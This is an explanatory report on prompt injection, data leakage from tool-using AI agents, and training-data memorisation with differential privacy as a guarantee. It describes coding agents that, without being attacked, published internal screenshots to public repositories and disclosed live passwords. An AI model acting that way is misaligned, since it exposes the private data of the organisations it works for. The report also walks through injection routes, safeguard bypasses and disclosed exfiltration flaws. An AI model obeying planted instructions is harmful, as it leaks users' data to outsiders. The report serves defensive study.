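# Prompt injection and data leakage in tool-using language models: can formal guarantees be achieved?

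## How can text that an AI assistant reads take control of it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. An attacker writes an instruction into something the software handles as data, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. If the software can also act, by sending messages or fetching pages, the attacker can make it pass private information to a stranger. Some defences try to make the model harder to fool. Others restrict the program around the model, and a few of those come with proofs.

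A language model computes which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text, and it produces a reply by repeating that step. The model can draw only on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text supplied with each query, which is called its context. An email assistant's context contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any emails the assistant has fetched so far.

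By itself, a model can only produce text. To let it act, a developer lists tools in its context. Tools are ordinary functions that, for example, search a mailbox or send an email. A model trained to use tools can then output a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Conventional code reads the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model. An agent is a program that repeats this exchange until the task is finished.

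### One request, step by step

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example close to everyday office use. A user asks an agent to summarise the recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. In a plain agent of the kind these Microsoft researchers describe, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The agent program assembles the context: a system message with the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools, and a user message with the request. It sends all of this to the model.
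2. The model outputs a tool call asking for a mailbox search on "Project X".
3. The program recognises the tool call by its structure, runs the search, and appends the emails it finds to the conversation as a tool message.
4. The program sends the model the whole conversation again, now with the emails in it. The model outputs a second tool call, which asks for an email to the manager with the summary as its text.
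5. The program sends that email, appends a confirmation and queries the model once more. This time the output is a plain reply to the user, and the loop stops.

The prompt keeps growing because the program includes the history in every query. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that the company's coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A sentence that enters the prompt early is therefore still there many steps later, unless the program removes it.

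Suppose one of the emails comes from an outsider. It mentions Project X, so the search returns it, and it contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an address the outsider controls. That instruction enters the context at step 3. At step 4, the model may request an email to the manager, to the outsider, or to one and then the other. Either request is a well-formed call to a tool the task needs. The simplest agent that Costa and colleagues describe runs whatever call the model requests, so the only safeguard in that design is the model's own behaviour.

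### Why the model has no hard boundary to go by

Each message in the context has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), and special markers show where one role ends and the next begins. Developers also train models to rank the roles, so that a model should treat tool messages as information and never as commands. But the program joins all the messages into one string before the model processes them, and the markers are just more tokens in that string. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) says that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". The ranking of roles is learned behavior, so the model can fail to follow it.

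Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak the markers are. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then gave the model text written in the style of a user but placed inside tool markers. In three of the models, the classifier put the probability of "user" between 79% and 88%, when it should have been near zero if the markers governed the model's internal state.

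The same team ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data and grouped them by how strongly the model confused the roles. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the least confused group and 70% in the most confused. This is a correlation, and confusion may not fully explain the difference. But in a separate experiment, the researchers reworded hostile text to remove its imitated style while keeping its argument, and the success rate dropped from 61% to 10%. The model seems to rely heavily on style to identify roles, although the markers are supposed to serve that purpose.

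### The database comparison

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, instead followed an order contained in it. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed calling this "prompt injection", after an old attack on databases.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds an SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then get the database to execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The website sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as part of the command.

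Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one slot for the instruction and other slots for data. One OpenAI model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but it still followed instructions placed in the input. By April 2023 he had added a note saying the idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

The cure for SQL injection relies on the database engine's fixed grammar, which settles which characters form the command before anything runs. A language model has no such grammar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Putting data in its own labelled field changes the model's input but not how the model processes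 it. He concludes that there may never be a full cure of the kind SQL has. This is an engineer's judgement about how models work, and whether it can be proved is a separate question.

### Who is attacking whom

In Goodside's examples, the person typing was also the attacker, which limits the harm in many settings. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can plant text where the system will later retrieve it, without ever interacting with the system directly. They demonstrated this against Bing's chat assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser, including text invisible to the user. They also named email assistants as a likely target, since anyone can put text into an inbox by sending a message.

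The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes the two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, who tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the main user is often the victim. The Project X email is an example of indirect injection. Researchers have since reported leaks through indirect injection from many commercial products.

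People often confuse both forms with jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained about this confusion. Injection and jailbreaking do overlap, since a planted email may use jailbreaking techniques, and some researchers count certain jailbreaks as injections. But the outsider in the Project X example only asks the model to forward an email, a routine request that it would normally be right to follow if it came from the user. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to prevent this attack, because the request is harmful only because of who is making it.

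### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this situation the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for optional debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

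The user had no right to alter the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the accident to the fact that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given action. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not choose it as the output file.

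An email assistant is also a deputy. It holds the user's authority over the mailbox and can end up using it for an outsider who has none. The remedy does not transfer well to language models. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right capability to each. A language model has no such lines because its output depends on the whole context at once, and a tool call carries no record of whose sentence prompted it.

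David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason and recommends limiting what a confused model can do. He likes the rule that a model processing a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent that reads mail from strangers should have only tools that one would give to a stranger. The Project X request fits the rule poorly because the task involves both reading strangers' mail and having the power to send mail.

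### What the attacker can write and what the attacker can see

A claim that an agent is secure means little without a threat model, which lists what is trusted and what the attacker can do. Costa and colleagues use a fairly standard one. They trust the user, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model. They trust the model only in the sense that they assume nobody has tampered with it, and they still expect hostile text to fool it. The attacker can alter data that tools bring in from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of certain tool calls, but can't read the exchange between the agent and the model. In the running example, the outsider writes one email and sees whatever arrives at their own address.

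*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who writes the hostile text and also chooses which passages the model will treat as instructions and when it will obey them. The advantage of this deliberately pessimistic assumption is that security depends on trusting other parts of the system rather than on the model's good behaviour. One of these parts is a runtime monitor, ordinary non-AI code that allows or denies each tool call under fixed rules.

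Dongol also distinguishes three attackers by what they can observe. The weakest sees the content and order of the messages that reach it, a stronger one also sees their timing, and a third can see which requests the monitor refused. One agent in the paper is secure against the first attacker but leaks to the second, who learns something about a secret because a reply arrives one step early.

An attacker may not need to see any data to do harm. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) cites a case from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, in which a bill contains an instruction to also pay the attacker a fixed sum. An agent that obeys sends the money without revealing any secret. A proof that a system prevents leaks therefore does not necessarily show that it prevents unwanted actions.

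These threat models leave out some attackers. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes people who plant instructions in a tool's description, or who corrupt the agent's stored memory or the language model itself. A guarantee that assumes tool descriptions can be trusted does not protect against instructions planted in them.

### A measured rate and a guarantee

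Most evidence about defences consists of attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal in a test. A low rate applies only to the attacks tested, and a different attack may succeed far more often. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets, using OpenAI models of the GPT-5 generation. In a run of 100 attacks, ordinary injections succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. When the researchers kept the command and added text built around the weakness they had identified, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

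Even if attacks never changed, a small test could not rule out a low success rate. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each email independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is why Willison regards a product that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security. NIST also warns that evaluations describe a particular moment and may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

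A guarantee is a different kind of claim. It states that, if certain assumptions hold, a specified bad outcome will not happen whatever text the attacker writes. A single successful attack under those assumptions would disprove it. Proving it requires an argument about how the system works, because no number of failed attacks is enough.

In a small example from Dongol, an agent looks up its user's account number, reads an email from an outsider and shows the user a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, through which an injection could leak the number. The monitor withdraws that tool when the agent reads the email. The model may still obey the outsider and request a page, but the monitor blocks the request and the outsider receives nothing. A computer-checked proof shows that this holds for any wording of the email. The proof assumes that each obeyed instruction produces a single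 tool call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker can't see timing.

That agent never had to fetch a page to do its job, so losing the tool did no harm. The Project X assistant, however, has to send an email after reading the outsider's message. If the monitor withdrew the sending tool at that point, neither the outsider nor the manager would get anything.

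## What private data have AI assistants leaked, and by what route?

The Project X assistant can leak mail because it has access to a mailbox, reads a message from a stranger and can send email. Most commercial assistants are in a similar position, and many of them hold more than mail. Besides the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, an agent's context may contain fetched files, notes saved from earlier conversations, and any passwords or access keys that turn up along the way. An attacker who steers the model can try for any of it. (Text that a model memorised in training can also leak, but by a different route.)

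### The lethal trifecta

Willison attributes these leaks to a combination of three conditions, which he calls the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out through a channel that could reach the attacker.

Removing any one of these breaks the route, even if the model is easily fooled. An agent with no private data has none to leak. If it reads only text from trusted people, the attacker's instruction never reaches it. If it can't communicate outward, it may still follow the instruction and gather the data, but it can't send the data to the attacker.

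Outward channels are easy to overlook. An assistant can send data out by email, but also by fetching a web page or loading an image, because the program sends the address to a server and the address can contain data. A link can also carry data out if the user clicks it. Sometimes a single tool meets all three conditions. GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which researchers exploited in May 2025, could read issues posted by the public, read the user's private code, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the private material out.

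Willison lists seventeen such leaks between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This protects the product as sold, but attackers can still steer the model as easily as before. A user who connects tools from several suppliers can open a new channel that no supplier has checked.

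### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The rule is broader than Willison's conditions because it includes actions that "change state", such as payments. It therefore also covers the planted bill from the AgentDojo tests.

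Meta describes three designs for an email assistant much like the one in the Project X example. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders. It could read anyone's mail but run in a test environment that holds no sensitive data. Or it could have access to the whole mailbox but send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Restricting the recipients suits Project X because the agent only needs to write to the manager. The outsider could still distort the summary, because the model summarises the outsider's email along with the rest. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against misinformation in an agent's response.

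An agent may also change its combination of properties partway through a session, if the change cannot complete an attack. In Meta's example, the agent browses the open web with no access to private systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to them, and it cannot switch back. A task that needs all three properties at once requires supervision, typically by a person who approves each action. Meta concedes that people sometimes click through a warning without thinking.

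Meta reasonably describes the reduction in severity as deterministic, because ordinary software can enforce the restriction whatever the model does. But the rule does not prove that any particular product is secure. Someone still has to find every outward channel and every source of untrusted text, and companies have repeatedly missed one.

### One assistant, several exits

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attacker only had to send an email. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim did not need to open the email or click on anything. Copilot could reach emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Aim demonstrated that internal memos, strategic documents and personal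 identifiers could leak, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that neither the user nor an administrator would have seen any sign of it.

Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions. It had access to the company's data, processed mail from strangers, and could put data in a web address that led to the attacker's server. Aim reported the flaw in January, and Willison (2025) noted in June that it had been fixed.

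Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 in the public vulnerability record that GCVE (2025) reproduces, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation three days after the disclosure, so the entry does not cover later attacks. Microsoft told reporters that it had found no evidence of real attacks. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported a firmer statement from the company, that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data.

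Eighteen months later, on 3 December 2026, the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). An unread email was again enough to trigger them once Copilot retrieved it in response to an ordinary question from the user. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that data could leave in the address of an image, in a link inside a document that Copilot had created, or through code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access. Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of these leaks.

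With both the image and the document, other Microsoft services, not Copilot itself, contacted the attacker's server when they handled Copilot's output. So neither an inventory of the agent's own tools nor a proof limited to those tools would have covered these routes.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, so at least one stayed open for twelve weeks or more after Microsoft knew about it. Cato says it knows of no affected customers. Faisal points out that each ability Microsoft added to Copilot, such as rendering images or running code, gave data a new way to leave.

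### Chat history, memory and login codes

An assistant can hold private data even without access to a mailbox. In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI showed that when a user asked Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarise a hostile web page, the attacker could obtain the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and current conversation. Grok did not have to search for the conversation because it was already in the context. The untrusted content came from the web page, and the data could leave because Grok was able to contact an outside address.

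The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026) reports Adversa's estimate that the attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Adversa told xAI about the leak on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica, also reports no fix by then.

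In the same month, the security company Varonis published CoSnitch, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot. Here the victim did have to click a link, which made Copilot run a request the attacker had written. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that this click alone exposed whatever the victim had shared with Copilot in their sessions. If the victim had also connected Gmail, Drive or a calendar, the attacker could get email addresses, passwords in messages, stored files and appointments.

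Varonis researchers asked Copilot why it refused certain requests. Its answers disclosed how its safeguards worked, and the researchers used this information to get around them. This first leak exposed no personal data, but it led to the more serious one. Microsoft learned of the flaws in December 2025 and fixed them in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

CoSnitch also allowed a hostile page that Copilot summarised to plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory of the victim. Varonis warned that these instructions would survive even a password change. This complicates the Rule of Two, which counts an agent's properties within one session, because a later session might read nothing from outside and still begin with an attacker's instructions in its context. A designer who follows the rule therefore has to treat memory as untrusted content, unless the system has always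 kept untrusted text out of it.

Some of the data leaked in these cases gives access to more data. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (June 2026) warned of a flaw called SearchLeak that exposed emails, files and one-time login codes. A code stolen before it expires could help an attacker enter the account directly, where restrictions on the assistant would not apply.

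### A hijacking without hostile text

An assistant's authority can also be misused without hidden instructions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes July research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click came from the user. Any other extension in the same browser could therefore make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, Claude read them silently.

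Manifold demonstrated access to the data, which is one step short of sending it to an outsider. The demonstration still matters for any claim of security, because the model carried out a genuine built-in request as intended. A model completely immune to prompt injection would have done the same, since the mistake was in the ordinary code that accepted the click.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

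Researchers staged all of these attacks to show that they were possible. For EchoLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak, the maker or the finder also reported no sign that criminals had already exploited the flaw. These reports are only slightly reassuring, because a victim of EchoLeak would have seen nothing unusual to report, and outsiders cannot search Microsoft's records.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that cybercriminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This shows intent more than damage, since a tool can be developed without being used to steal anything.

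AI agents have leaked real users' data, though the leaks have not always been publicly linked to prompt injection. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, November 2026) reported that a flaw in the coding agent Grok Build had let sensitive data leak from thousands of users, including the company that makes it.

### Leaks with no attacker

In the best-documented exposure of real organisations' data, some coding agents posted screenshots in public because they could not attach them to GitHub pull requests. Developers often ask an agent to prove that it has fixed a screen in an application, and a screenshot is the natural proof. But GitHub accepted image uploads for pull requests only through a browser, and coding agents work from the command line.

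Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the security firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal account and uploaded screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow Labs contacted the manufacturer. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved this upload method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of which showed unreleased features. Anyone could have downloaded the images, but that doesn't mean anyone hostile downloaded them.

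Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a test version of the game Minesweeper. Without any planted instruction, the agent created a public repository for screenshots from a private one, because it could not attach them and reasoned that it had to host them elsewhere.

Passwords have leaked in a similar way. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables, where passwords are often kept, and disclosed live passwords.

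In another case, secrets leaked through the agent's ordinary record-keeping. Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" feature saves a developer's approvals in a local settings file. Secrets ended up in that file too, and developers published it along with their code. The security firm Apiiro counted 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories and another 1,160 in places such as project histories and saved agent transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026).

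A guarantee against prompt injection would not have prevented these leaks, because none of them involved an injection. The Rule of Two might not have prevented them either. An agent that works on private code, reads nothing from outsiders and can publish its results has only two of the rule's three properties. Meta's own example of an internal coding agent has this combination, and Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes.

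A runtime monitor that refused to send internal images to any public address could have stopped the screenshots from leaking, whether an attacker, a confused model or an overeager one had requested the upload. The monitor would have to know which images are internal, and some systems track this by labeling data. The agent's uploads would also have to pass through the monitor, but the manufacturer's agent ran on an employee's laptop and published through a personal account, where the security team couldn't see it.

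## Can a model be guaranteed not to reveal its training data?

An assistant with no mailbox and no tools can still leak data, because a model can reproduce parts of its training text word for word. The text appears in an ordinary reply, so a runtime monitor that checks tool calls would not stop it. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the model itself that limits this kind of leak, and Google has trained a small model that has it. The guarantee limits what that model can reveal about any one short stretch of its training text. This is weaker than a guarantee that protects a person, and the model performs noticeably worse than ordinary models of its size.

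### Memorised text

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token of the training text more probable. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model could best meet this goal by memorising all of that text. Many people assumed that large models did not do this, because developers trained them on enormous datasets, often in a single pass, and the models predicted new text almost as well as their training text.

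That comparison is an average, and Carlini and colleagues looked for exceptions in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They selected 1,800 outputs that looked memorised and, with OpenAI's help, checked them against the training data. More than 600 were verbatim copies. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and one gave a person's full contact details. The model had memorised some passages that appeared in only one training document, and larger versions of GPT-2 leaked more than smaller ones.

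All of this text was already on the public web. The researchers argue that reproducing it can still violate privacy, because someone who posts a phone number for users of a software project has not agreed to have it appear in unrelated conversations.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr and colleagues, 2023) extended the finding to gigabytes of text from open models. It also showed that ChatGPT's training as a chatbot normally kept it from reciting memorised text but had not removed that text. When the researchers pushed ChatGPT out of its usual conversational style, it emitted training data at 150 times its normal rate.

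### Telling memorisation from a good guess

Researchers usually test for leakage by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50. They call a match "extraction". But a capable model can also complete a common phrase that was never in its training data, so a match alone is weak evidence that the model memorized the passage.

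Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model reproduces text that it could not have memorised. They tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

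A long exact match between a model's output and its training data is good evidence of memorisation. Failing to extract a passage is poor evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, because a different prompt or sampling method might still produce it.

A second kind of test, membership inference, determines only whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be sensitive, for example if all the records came from patients at one clinic. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tried one of the strongest known methods on models of up to a billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), with limited success. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the method would pick the right one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.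 This too is an average, so a few records could be much easier to identify.

### Whole novels

A model can memorise little of its training data on average and still memorise nearly all of a particular book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books, and found that most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from a large collection of pirated books, and less than 1% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Repetition is a known cause of memorisation, and popular books are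 quoted all over the web, which may explain the difference.

Companies add safeguards to their commercial assistants to prevent this sort of recitation. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these assistants in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards to extract the text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies, and newer models have since replaced all four.

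A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, by comparing it with a newer book by the same author that the model had never seen. But only 12.3% of the book had a 95% chance of being produced verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least likely passages that counted as memorised had a probability of around 10⁻²¹, just above that of any passage in the newer book. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing one of them.

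Language models can reproduce training data even when nobody is trying to extract it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the outputs of three open models against their entire training datasets and counted those with a verbatim run of at least 50 tokens. The share was 0.4% to 0.9% when the prompts were everyday sentences and 9.0% to 13.6% when they were the openings of real training documents. With no prompt, it reached 41.4% for one model, OLMo 3.

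Most of the unprompted text was harmless boilerplate such as software licences and coding exercises, which occur many times in the data. But some of the long runs occurred only once. Removing duplicates before training therefore helps without settling the matter, as Carlini and colleagues had already warned in 2020. (These were also models without chatbot training, which could change the rates in either direction.)

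### A limit on what one record can change

All of these tests search for leaks and may miss some. Differential privacy instead requires the model to be hard to tell apart from one that the developer might have trained without a given record.

Let M be the training procedure, which has some randomness in it. Let D be the training data and D′ the same data with one record removed. Let S be any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete "Her number is" with a certain phone number. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets in either order and every S,

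Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This is the definition in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) and throughout the field. The left side is the probability of getting a result in S when the record is present. The right side multiplies the probability when the record is absent by e^ε, where e is about 2.718, and adds δ. So ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result, and a smaller ε is more private. The δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases where the factor fails. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published a record outright with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. If both were zero, no record could have any effect, so the model could learn nothing from anyone's data. This is close to the noninterference that some agent designs aim for.

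If ε = 2 and δ is ignored, nothing about the model can raise an observer's odds that the training data included a record by more than a factor of e², or about 7.4. An observer who starts with a 1% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 99, can reach odds of at most 7.4 to 99, which is a probability of about 6.9%. An observer who starts at 50% could reach 88%. A real attack may fall far short of these limits, but ε = 2 does not make membership undetectable.

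The limit is more reassuring for secrets that are hard to guess. Suppose one record contains a random ten-digit number. A model trained without that record would have a one in ten billion chance of producing the number on any one try. Training on the record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in ten billion, plus δ.

This protection holds whatever method the attacker uses. Differential privacy has a property called post-processing, which means that no further computation on the trained weights can weaken the protection unless it goes back to the original data. The same e^ε and δ limit therefore applies whether an attacker queries the model for years or downloads it and analyzes its weights. Filters and refusal training offer no comparable guarantee.

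### How training achieves it

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would make the model predict those examples better. One unusual example can have a large gradient and so leave a recognisable mark. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, prevents this as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of being in it.
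2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient g is longer than a fixed limit C, the program multiplies it by C/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is its length, so that its length becomes exactly C. It leaves shorter gradients alone.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise from a bell curve whose standard deviation is σ × C. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the weights.
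5. It repeats this for every step of training, and an accounting program works out the total ε and δ.

After clipping, no example can shift the sum by more than C, and the noise is about as large, so an observer can't be sure whether a shift came from the example or from chance. The random batches also help, because the observer doesn't know which steps involved the example.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on batch size, so a bigger batch dilutes it. Google's VaultGemma used a σ of about 0.61 and batches of roughly 518,000 sequences, over 100,000 steps. It was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had roughly a one in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch. Batches this large take a lot of computing power. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise using the available computing power to train a much smaller model with much larger batches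 than one would normally choose.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has a billion parameters, which is small compared with a commercial assistant. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Google also ran the extraction test on about a million training passages, counting both exact continuations and those within 10% of the original. It found no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some. This result is a useful check that the software worked, but it adds little to the guarantee, which also covers passages and extraction methods that the test did not try.

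Private training lowered VaultGemma's benchmark scores. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 11.2, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, scored 39.8. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1, Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0, and the much older GPT-2 scored 47.9. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

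VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the corresponding Wikipedia article. On science topics, the checker found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles postdate its training data and were probably in VaultGemma's. The checker often disagreed with human judges about individual claims, but when people rated a related pair of models, fine-tuned with and without differential privacy, they also found the differentially private one less accurate.

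Noise seems to spread the model's predictions over more alternatives, including false ones. To test how often a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it under private training, the researchers trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, repeating some of them up to 60 times in each pass through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them. The tiny dataset exaggerates the problem, because there are few other examples to dilute the noise, and VaultGemma did learn some facts at ε = 2. But a fact that matters to only a few people will rarely be repeated often enough to be learned. Private records are facts of this kind, so part of the loss is intended.

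In June 2026, Google was still presenting VaultGemma as its evidence that the method works at production scale. That month, Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, described how companies could fine-tune models on their own confidential documents. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training, which needs far less computing power than training one from scratch. But private fine-tuning protects only the company's documents. It does not erase a phone number that the original model memorised, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

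### What counts as one record

The definition protects "one record", and the developer decides what counts as one. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. A long document fills many sequences, and a person may appear in thousands. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to provide it.

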